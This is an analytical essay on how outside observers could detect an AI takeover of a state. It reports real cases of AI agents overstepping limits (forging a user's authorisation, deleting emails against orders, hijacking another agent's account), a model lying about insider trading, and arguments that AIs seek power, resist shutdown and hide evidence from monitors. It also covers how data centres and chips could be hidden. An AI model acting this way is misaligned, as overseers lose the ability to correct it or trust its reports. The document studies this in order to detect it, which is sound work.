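Bollinger and colleagues give their highest ratings to transcripts that users post online, because a project has already collected them on a large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches for real cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports the Observatory's results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

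Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X that mentioned AI along with a problem or a strong reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap AI model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. These are the "183,000 transcripts" often cited in accounts of the project, although most showed nothing credible. A stronger model then scored each post from 0 to 9. Only 895 scored 5 or more, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

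A post scores 5 if it contains clear evidence and if scheming, or something related to it, explains the behaviour better than an ordinary error would. At this score, the evidence is still partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Two human experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring, and the model agreed with their combined judgement slightly better than they agreed with each other.

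In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Some lower-scoring incidents are more relevant to the question of who governs. One agent wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, acted on it, and then claimed that the user had sent it. Another kept deleting emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. A third lost its access to a chat service and took over another agent's account to continue posting. An AI behind a figurehead might also forge approvals, ignore orders and evade bans, but these incidents happened in small private projects, and the people affected noticed.

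Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7. More people talking about scheming therefore cannot easily explain the whole increase. But several companies released more capable agents in the same period, and many more people may have started using them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not know how many interactions took place without incident, so they cannot say whether any given agent had become more likely to scheme.

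Later figures make the trend less clear. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, puts the Observatory's count for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double June's. If the counting method did not change, June was well below the 319 of February and March, and July only returned to about that level.

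The Observatory covers one social network, where programmers and AI enthusiasts are over-represented. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect it to miss much of what happens in government and in companies with confidentiality rules. It also finds only behaviour that a user noticed and was free to publish. An official under rule by advice would notice nothing, and one who did notice something might be afraid to post it, so a state with no reported incidents could be well run, secretive or captured.

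It is also difficult to distinguish scheming from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have pursued a different goal or misunderstood its instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the most harmful incidents were among the hardest to attribute to scheming.

A foreign service that knew which model a rival's ministries had installed could make limited use of the data. Reports that the model had forged approvals elsewhere would be a reason to look harder at those ministries, but they would not show that it had forged any there. The warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also cannot show what has happened in a particular state. They run from no observed signs to signs in research alone, then to isolated incidents in real use, and then to higher levels. The Observatory's results seem to put the world at the level of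 isolated incidents or higher, but they do not single out any country.

### Why AI use is weak evidence of AI control

By late 2024, AI helped write a noticeable share of official text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the AI-assisted share of United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% to 10.1% during the first three quarters of 2023 and reached 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. For the UN's teams in individual countries, the figure was 11–14% in most regions and about 20% in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures are two years old and describe an international body that its officials plainly still run.

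Politicians have been open about using AI as well. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The next month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would take charge of public tenders. Diella is a highly conspicuous sign of AI in government but very weak evidence of capture, because a human prime minister appointed it in public and could remove it.

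Suppose that 95 out of 100 governments that delegate to AI under human control issue AI-drafted decrees, and that every AI-controlled state would do so. An analyst who found such decrees would learn almost nothing about which kind of government issued them. The evidence could even be misleading, because a misaligned AI that wanted to avoid attention could write in the ministry's old style, while honest officials pasted in chatbot text unedited.

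Evidence about how officials treat the AI's work is more useful. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports from an active conflict in which officers spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each target an AI system proposed, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, before approving it. They did not examine how the system had chosen the target, so although a human formally made each decision, they had little chance of catching a mistake. This is still delegation, not AI control, if the officers' commanders could stop using the system. But it shows how a government's officials could continue to sign every order after they had stopped refusing any. A foreign government that obtained approval records could check whether officials ever rejected the AI's proposals and what happened when they did.

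### Comparing what officials believe with the facts

The trace that best fits rule by advice is an AI system giving its overseers plausible explanations while hiding what it is doing. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research in which an AI model managing investments under pressure traded illegally on inside information, then invented a justification when questioned. They consider this kind of concealment the detection problem that existing security methods are least prepared to handle.

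Foreign governments have an advantage over the officials an AI advises, because they have their own satellites, spies and statistics. If an intelligence service intercepts a rival's ministers privately telling each other that a neighbour has moved its missiles, and knows the missiles have not moved, something has misinformed the ministers. One such error means little, but a series of errors that all pushed the ministers towards giving the AI more authority would be much harder to explain as chance.

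Human advisers also mislead their leaders, to please them or to protect a budget. Comparing ministries could help analysts tell whether false beliefs came from human advisers or from the AI system. If ministers who relied on the system held those beliefs and colleagues who used older channels did not, the system would be the likely source. Analysts would still have to find out whether it was misaligned, badly made or repeating what a human had told it to say.

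## Reading a state's spending, construction and treatment of its people

Few foreign intelligence services will ever learn what a rival's ministers privately believe. They can more easily observe what the government spends, what it builds and how its people live. This evidence may reveal the government's aims even if its own officials do not know who is setting them.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

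Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that AI systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. More computers and electricity would help both an AI whose goal is to maximise a country's grain exports and one whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Both would fail if someone switched them off or changed their goals, so they have reason to protect themselves. As long as people could still stop them, they also have reason to hide what they are doing.

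Turner and colleagues later formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals make it optimal to keep more options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The proof assumes a perfect planner, so it does not establish that AI systems trained by today's methods behave this way. An AI with a modest goal might also want few resources, and a cautious one might wait to seize them as long as doing so could alarm people.

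Human governments want resources, security and secrecy too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI chips to become a basis of national power, because a country could use them to replace or multiply its workers. China is building more than 250 AI data centres, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report by Strider, a company that sells intelligence research. Governments also have reason to guard such sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had targeted a facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

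Building data centres, guarding them and saying little about them is weak evidence of AI control. Analysts could learn more from what a government gives up to keep them running. In an electricity shortage, a ruthless human ruler might cut power to hospitals before data centres. Cutting power to his own palace and his supporters' factories before the data centres would be much stranger, because human rulers usually want resources for comfort, prestige or staying in office.

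### Why states look after their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to watch how a state treats its population. Elections, courts and rulers' consciences give a state reasons to serve its people, but it also depends on those people to pay taxes, do the work that keeps the economy running, and serve in the army and police. A government that treats them badly enough risks strikes, emigration and mutiny.

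If AI provided the labour, the revenue and the security forces, the government would lose this reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think elections and laws might then protect people less well, because citizens would have little left to bargain with. They expect people to lose influence over the economy and culture too, and think losses in one area would speed up losses in the others.

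Gradual disempowerment could produce a state that neglects its people even if no AI seizes power or wants to, and no single misaligned AI directs the state. This could happen as companies replace staff because their competitors have, and ministries automate benefits offices to save money.

Oil states are a partial comparison. A government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens, and many political scientists think this makes it less accountable to them. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and the Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens. Strong institutions or a ruler's fear of unrest can protect people long after the state stops needing their taxes. Neither example shows what would happen if a government no longer needed human soldiers or police, since oil cannot replace them.

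A state that treats its people well could still be under AI control, as the "race" ending of *AI 2027* illustrates. An AI that still needed workers or wanted to avoid a revolt would have good reason to keep people comfortable.

### Signs that a state no longer needs people

If a misaligned AI were preparing to do without humans, the state might start running its mines, power stations, arms factories and data centres without workers. But a human government at war would also automate its factories to free workers for the front, and one with an ageing population might automate them even in peacetime. Forethought notes that a small group planning a coup could also use AI to develop weapons without workers who might expose the plan.

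Automation would be harder to explain in a country at peace, with many unemployed people willing to do the work cheaply. It would matter most at the sites that keep the AI running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the main obstacle to training large AI models under the sea is the amount of hands-on maintenance the machines need. Data centres on land need such maintenance too, and the technicians who do it could probably interfere with an AI. A large data centre that ran for a year without technicians or deliveries of spare parts would be more worrying than a car factory full of robots, because people might have lost one of their last ways to stop the AI.

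A fall in public welfare would be easier to see. Refugees could describe it, and foreign doctors, food prices and satellite images of city lights could help confirm it if official statistics were false. But human rulers have sometimes made their people suffer greatly for a national plan. The Soviet Union exported grain during the famine of the early 1930s to help pay for industrial machinery. Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania rationed food and heating in the 1980s while paying off its foreign debt.

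If people are getting poorer because of austerity, analysts should be able to find a shortage of money or debts that the government is repaying. If the cause is war, the army should gain what civilians lose. AI control would become more plausible if revenue was rising, the country was at peace, and officials and officers were losing their privileges along with everyone else. Even then, a human leader might be making everyone sacrifice to win a race for better AI, much as Stalin did to increase steel production. Analysts would need to know whether that leader could still change the plan.

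The most direct evidence about who controls a state is the removal of posts whose holders can halt decisions, such as the officer who must confirm an order to fire, the treasury official who releases large payments, and the grid engineer who can cut off a data centre. Wartime governments often remove such posts to act faster, and governments short of money may abolish them to save on salaries. Autocrats tend to keep the posts and fill them with loyal people.

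A human ruler would normally want to keep a way to switch off the AI, if only for personal protection. It would be strange for a government to abolish every post whose holder could do so, particularly if this saved little in salaries and nobody else was given the same power. A human ruler could still have made that decision, since one who feared treason might trust machines more than engineers.

Analysts could also watch what happens when a war or financial crisis ends. Under human rule, soldiers would usually go back to civilian jobs, rationing would ease, and officials would try to recover their old powers. Human governments sometimes keep emergency measures for decades, so if the measures stayed in place, that would be only modest evidence of AI control.

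### What outsiders can see of chips, power and buildings

The largest AI data centres are easy to spot. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Smaller sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection changes with size, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). The table combines its findings with the power estimate for 100,000 chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

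| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that looks too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

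A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside one this small would stand out. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10,000-chip threshold on this one project, and they accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

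Electricity records could help reveal data centres, which use a large and steady amount of power, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Foreign governments would also need the power company's cooperation or a way to steal its records, and the rival state could avoid the grid by building its own generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

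Tracking chips from the factory is another method, but smuggling has made it less reliable. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Public records show only a small part of this trade. The research group C4ADS (2026) found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026.

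Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, since the missing chips probably do not all belong to one owner.

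### How likely a hidden data centre is to be found

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them. If a government was hiding them, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how likely that is.

A government could hide a data centre in a mine, under the sea or in an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes the ordinary building as the easiest to set up, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. A government could also spread AI training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that progress in this kind of training makes undeclared clusters harder to find.

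The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published a more explicit estimate of how much AI computing power China could hide. In 2026 it proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and hides the chips competently, and that the United States carries out the plan well.

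Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, gives a similar figure, with 1.5% hidden and the rest traced. The group behind the plan calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

These figures are too optimistic for a foreign service investigating a possible AI takeover, because they depend on an agreement to share chip records and allow inspections, and no such agreement exists. Without one, a state could probably hide more. The ten-year estimate also assumes that the secret project starts far behind, but an AI that already controlled a government might be one of the most capable systems in the world.

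Such an AI might not need a hidden data centre, since it could run on the government's declared machines. Even for American sites, Epoch AI warns that after a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

A large site that the state's leaders did not know about would be more revealing. A foreign intelligence service might discover such a site by comparing satellite images with ministers' private conversations. But human governments also keep secrets from their senior officials. Harry Truman learned the details of America's atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. So analysts would need to find out whether any human had approved the site and could close it.

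### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will not wait for certainty about a rival's AI before acting. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discouraged nuclear attacks during the Cold War.

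The reasoning starts from superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival that built it could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would have reason to stop the project either way, so they would not need to know whether humans or an AI governed the rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions:

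- Spies read developers' messages and gain access to their devices and buildings.
- Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of a model or make its chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks damage data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy the same targets.
- The conflict spreads to attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

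"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state could not easily protect itself by putting data centres deep underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. The paper therefore argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking AI dominance, already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

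Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, would work less well after an AI had captured a state, because ruining its next training run would leave the existing system in charge. The threat of sabotage would also give human governments another reason to hide data centres and limit the number of engineers who could shut them down, so both are weaker evidence of AI control.

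### Whether rivals can observe each other well enough

MAIM depends on states knowing when a rival is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they may not know. A state could mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the chips were for a national cloud service. It could also miss a new design that made a much smaller number of chips far more powerful.

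The article's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. Anyone who judged DeepSeek's progress only by its chips and buildings would have underestimated it.

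R1 supports a narrower conclusion than the article draws. DeepSeek published the model, so the episode does not show how long a breakthrough would stay secret. R1 also roughly matched an American model that was already available, so DeepSeek had not secretly taken the lead. The larger disagreement is over how far better algorithms can replace hardware. If they can replace most of it, counting chips will give little warning. The AI Futures Project expects a small hidden project to progress slowly because it thinks computing power would remain a severe limit.

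AI Frontiers raises three further problems with spying. A breakthrough could happen faster than spies could report it. AI is developed in many laboratories, some with several sites, so spies would have a lot to watch. Spying could also increase tension, because a government that steals information to monitor a rival's AI could use that information to build its own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on satellite images alone, and argue that a single unknown flaw in an office messaging service or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections, which AI systems might one day carry out without revealing company or military secrets. AI Frontiers replies that such tools do not exist and might arrive too late.

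The engineers' messages would be more useful for recognising AI control than the number of chips. They could show whether the people who maintain a government's AI have recently tried to change its instructions or shut it down, and whether those attempts succeeded.

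## Turning signs into a probability and a decision

A foreign intelligence service that had collected signs from a rival's texts, networks, budgets and building sites would still have to judge how likely it was that an AI had taken control, and whether to act. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, faced a similar problem in the 1980s when it drew up a long list of signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The analogy is limited because the KGB was looking for a human decision to start a war, but it shows what can go wrong when an intelligence service tries to detect a rare catastrophe from everyday signs.

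### Operation RYaN

The KGB announced Operation RYaN in May 1981, at a conference where its chairman, Yuri Andropov, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, claimed that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The name is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, KGB headquarters sent its London station seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones in February 1983. Officers had to find out where British leaders might shelter and how much blood the blood banks held. They also had to watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, as well as the heads of churches and banks.

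By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, reported that it could cover 226 of them. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), gives examples such as unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums closing to evacuate artefacts, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Some reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war, and most could easily have had an innocent explanation.

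The KGB also had a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent American body, described in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The model reportedly combined tens of thousands of weighted military, economic and political factors to score Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a surprise attack at 60 percent, but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45 percent. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

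This score measured relative strength, and KGB analysts assumed that a much stronger United States might attack. A poor year for the Soviet economy could therefore raise the alarm even if nothing had changed in Washington.

The list of observed signs had no comparable scoring system, as far as the surviving papers show. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked or weighted the signs, or decided how many would amount to a warning. The two services mentioned the danger of a false conclusion but apparently never worked out how to avoid one.

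KGB officers also had strong reasons to report alarming news. Headquarters wanted a report every two weeks even when they had nothing new, and officers had to pass on worrying information whether or not they believed it. According to the advisory board, none of the political officers working on RYaN in London thought an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief. The station still sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow, and Moscow responded by demanding more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, called this a vicious circle.

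KGB officers risked little by forwarding a worthless sign, but they might share the blame for a catastrophe if they left out a real one. In September 1984 the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, wrote that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike", according to the National Security Archive (2018). Benjamin Fischer, in a study for the CIA (1997), writes that the KGB neglected its normal precautions when collecting this intelligence. The reporting was also hard to stop, and the KGB was still compiling monthly summaries in April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

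### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were already very poor. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. NATO also changed the exercise that year, using a new message format and simulating each stage of alert from normal readiness upwards.

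Several entries on the RYaN list matched what NATO was doing. The United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe for the wider series of exercises, staff wore protective gear against simulated chemical attacks, and nuclear communications changed. But Schaefer and colleagues compare the exercise with a full list from November 1984, so KGB officers may not have had all of these entries a year earlier.

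Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases. No such alert had taken place. He said the telegram implied that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun.

Soviet forces did respond unusually. The advisory board reports that air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet commanders also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November.

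Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the alert in East Germany on 5 November. By his own account, reproduced in an *Editorial Note* in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he advised his commander that there was too little evidence to raise American readiness. The alert ended without incident. Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known what he learned later.

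### How close the scare came to war

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. But in 1990, after reviewing hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the advisory board had little doubt that the Able Archer exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought that at least some Soviet forces had prepared to pre-empt or answer an attack launched under cover of the exercise. It wrote that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations "on a hair trigger", but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

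Miles argues that there was no near miss. He describes RYaN as a research project years from completion. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that his service had not yet made the fundamental decisions about RYaN. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, next met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, already a member, said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention.

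Miles also says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script moved to using nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. The advisory board says only that the alert had ended by 11 November, so this argument depends on the exact date. The claim that the exercise nearly caused a war rests mainly on Gordievsky's testimony, and nobody has found his telegram in an archive.

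Miles makes a strong case that war was not close, but a weaker one that the Soviets were not really afraid. Much of his evidence comes from former Soviet officials, who had reason to deny that they had panicked, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The board had access to secret reports that historians still cannot fully read. According to the *Editorial Note*, the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear". Some commanders clearly took unusual precautions, but no public evidence shows that the leadership considered attacking first.

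RYaN looks like a poor warning system on either account. If the board is right, its reporting fed a false alarm that could have led to war. If Miles is right, the officials who built it did not trust it enough to rely on it.

### Updating the odds

Analysts can avoid some of the KGB's mistakes by asking how much each sign should change their minds. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds. If the probability of AI control is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

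odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which analysis of competing hypotheses leaves out. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a sign if the state is AI-controlled, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is not. If 50% of AI-controlled states and 10% of other states would show a sign, its likelihood ratio is 5.

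A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. KGB officers who had to send alarming reports would have sent them about as often in peacetime as before a war. Such reports have a ratio close to 1, so even a hundred of them should not convince anyone that war is coming. In the same terms, the observability critique of MAIM is that chip counts and buildings may have ratios too close to 1 to show who is winning the AI race.

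Suppose a foreign service starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a rival state is AI-controlled, and then observes three signs. All the numbers are illustrative.

- The government abolishes the posts whose holders could switch off its AI systems (likelihood ratio 5).
- Several ministries change policy on the same day without any leaks or quarrels (4).
- For a year, no official rejects an important AI recommendation (3).

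If the signs are independent, the service can multiply their ratios. But a small war cabinet that met in secret could explain both the lack of leaks and the lack of rejections. If so, each of these two signs might have a ratio of only 1.5.

| | All three signs independent | Leaks and rejections share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 | 5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 11.25 |
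| Odds after | 60 to 999 | 11.25 to 999 |
| Probability after | 5.7% | 1.1% |

Two signs can be much weaker evidence together if they share a cause. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 AI-controlled states would have no leaks and 300 would have no rejections, compared with 100 of every 1,000 other states for each sign. If the signs were independent, 120 AI-controlled states and 10 other states would show both, giving a combined ratio of 12. But if secret war cabinets cause both signs in the other states, the same 100 states would show both. If 225 AI-controlled states also show both, the combined ratio is only 2.25, equivalent to multiplying a ratio of 1.5 for each sign.

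Able Archer illustrates the same problem. One series of exercises explained the troop flights, protective gear and new nuclear communications, which might have looked like three separate warnings.

The calculation above groups all rival explanations together, which can mislead. Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.1% probability of AI control, a 0.9% probability of a coup by people whose AI obeys them, and a 99% probability of ordinary government. She then finds several independent signs, each of which would appear in 60% of AI-controlled states, 60% of coup states and 10% of ordinary ones.

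After three such signs, the probability of AI control is about 7%, but the probability of a coup is about 62%. More signs of this kind could eventually rule out ordinary government, but they could never raise the probability of AI control above 10%, because they fit a coup equally well. Raising it further would require evidence that is more likely under AI control than under a coup.

### When missing signs mean nothing

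The absence of a sign is also evidence. If 80% of AI-controlled states and 20% of other states would show a particular sign, then 20% of AI-controlled states and 80% of others would not. Failing to find it has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the odds of AI control should fall to a quarter of what they were.

An AI that hides the sign can change this. If only 20% of AI-controlled states then show the sign, its absence has a ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1, and analysts learn nothing from it. If only 5% show it, its absence has a ratio of about 1.2, which is slight evidence of AI control. Finding the sign would then be evidence against AI control, because ordinary governments, which have no reason to hide it, would show it four times as often.

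A service therefore cannot take reassurance from a clean record unless it knows that the AI would have had trouble producing one. It should give more weight to the absence of signs that are hard to hide, such as the electricity use of a very large data centre.

Sometimes a sign is missing because nobody was in a position to notice it. In November 1983 the Soviet air units facing central Europe secretly stopped flying, and American intelligence took about a week to notice. A weekend and the 7 November holiday seemed to explain the lack of flights. Perroots recalled that the Soviet alert never appeared in the American warning system, and that some of the most secret intercepts did not reach the relevant analysis centre. The system would probably have shown no warning whether or not the Soviets were on alert, so the lack of a warning was poor evidence that they weren't.

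### Watching many states for many years

Even a fairly reliable warning system will produce many false alarms if analysts use it often enough. Suppose a foreign service watches 50 states for ten years, and its system gives a false alarm for 1% of ordinary states each year. The service should expect about five false alarms over the decade, with a 99% chance of at least one.

Suppose that an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of capturing any given state each year, and that the system detects 80% of captures. Over 500 country-years, the service should expect 0.05 captures and 0.04 correct alarms. It should also expect about 5 false alarms, or 125 for every correct one, even though the system wrongly flags any given ordinary state only once in a hundred years on average.

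Long lists make this worse. If each of RYaN's 292 indicators had a 1% chance of appearing in any month for innocent reasons, and they were independent, an analyst searching the list would find at least one in about 95% of months.

A second, independent check helps considerably. If the service investigated every alarm with a method that confirmed 80% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, it would confirm about eight false alarms for every real one. But the two methods would have to draw on different sources.

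### The threshold for acting

To decide whether to act, a government must estimate the probability that a rival state is AI-controlled and also compare the loss from acting against a state that is not AI-controlled (F, for false alarm) with the loss from failing to act against one that is (M, for miss). In the simplest case, action against an AI-controlled state works perfectly and causes no loss.

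| | The state is AI-controlled | The state is not AI-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | F |
| Wait | M | 0 |

If the probability of AI control is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM. The government should act when waiting would cost more:

pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides and dividing by F + M gives:

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/51, or about 2%. In the example above, the probability is 5.7% if the three signs are independent, so the government should act, but 1.1% if two of them share a cause, so it should wait. Both calculations use the same observations, so the decision depends on whether analysts have noticed the possible link between the two signs.

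The advisory board recommended a similar approach in 1990, which it called comparative risk assessment. Analysts would give each explanation a rough probability and estimate the danger of wrongly rejecting it. The board accepted that in 1984 an analyst might reasonably, though in its view wrongly, have thought propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle more likely than genuine fear. But if the Americans dismissed a real fear, they might hold provocative exercises and increase the risk of war, whereas if they wrongly believed in it, they would be unlikely to do anything dangerous. They therefore had good reason to be careful even if they thought real fear was less likely.

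If a service with accurate probabilities acts on many cases just above a 2% threshold, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. Each action could still be justified, but ministers might stop listening after the third or fourth mistake, so the harm from a false alarm includes any loss of trust.

Action may also fail. If sabotage would prevent the loss only one time in five, the government should count only a fifth of M as the benefit of acting. The threshold then rises from 2% to about 9%, and even the 5.7% result would no longer justify sabotage.

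The formula can also give absurd results when M is enormous. If a miss could lead to human extinction, someone might set M at a million times F and conclude that a one-in-a-million chance justifies action. That might be reasonable for a telephone call but not for a missile strike, because striking a nuclear-armed state could itself kill millions of people, and F would have to include that risk.

### Cheap steps and drastic ones

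Each action has its own harms and benefits, so a government needs several thresholds. The figures below are again illustrative and share one scale, on which larger numbers mean greater harm.

| Step | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Suspend sales of AI chips for three months | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
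| Sabotage data centres | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Go to war | 100 | 50 | 67% |

At a probability of 1.1%, only extra intelligence collection is worthwhile. At 5.7%, suspending chip sales is also worthwhile. Both probabilities are far too low to justify sabotage or war.

Reversible steps deserve lower thresholds because they limit the harm a mistake can do. If analysts discover after three months that the rival's officials are still in control, the government can resume exports, but it cannot undo the bombing of a data centre, and the rival may already have retaliated. Reversible steps also give analysts time to find better evidence before the government considers anything more dangerous.

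A step that takes little money or effort can still provoke a dangerous response. If one air force raises its readiness as a precaution, the other side may see it as preparation for an attack. In February 1984, a Soviet military journal noted how hard it was to tell an exercise from an attack, according to the National Security Archive. A government should therefore be more willing to take steps that the rival cannot see or is unlikely to mistake for an attack.

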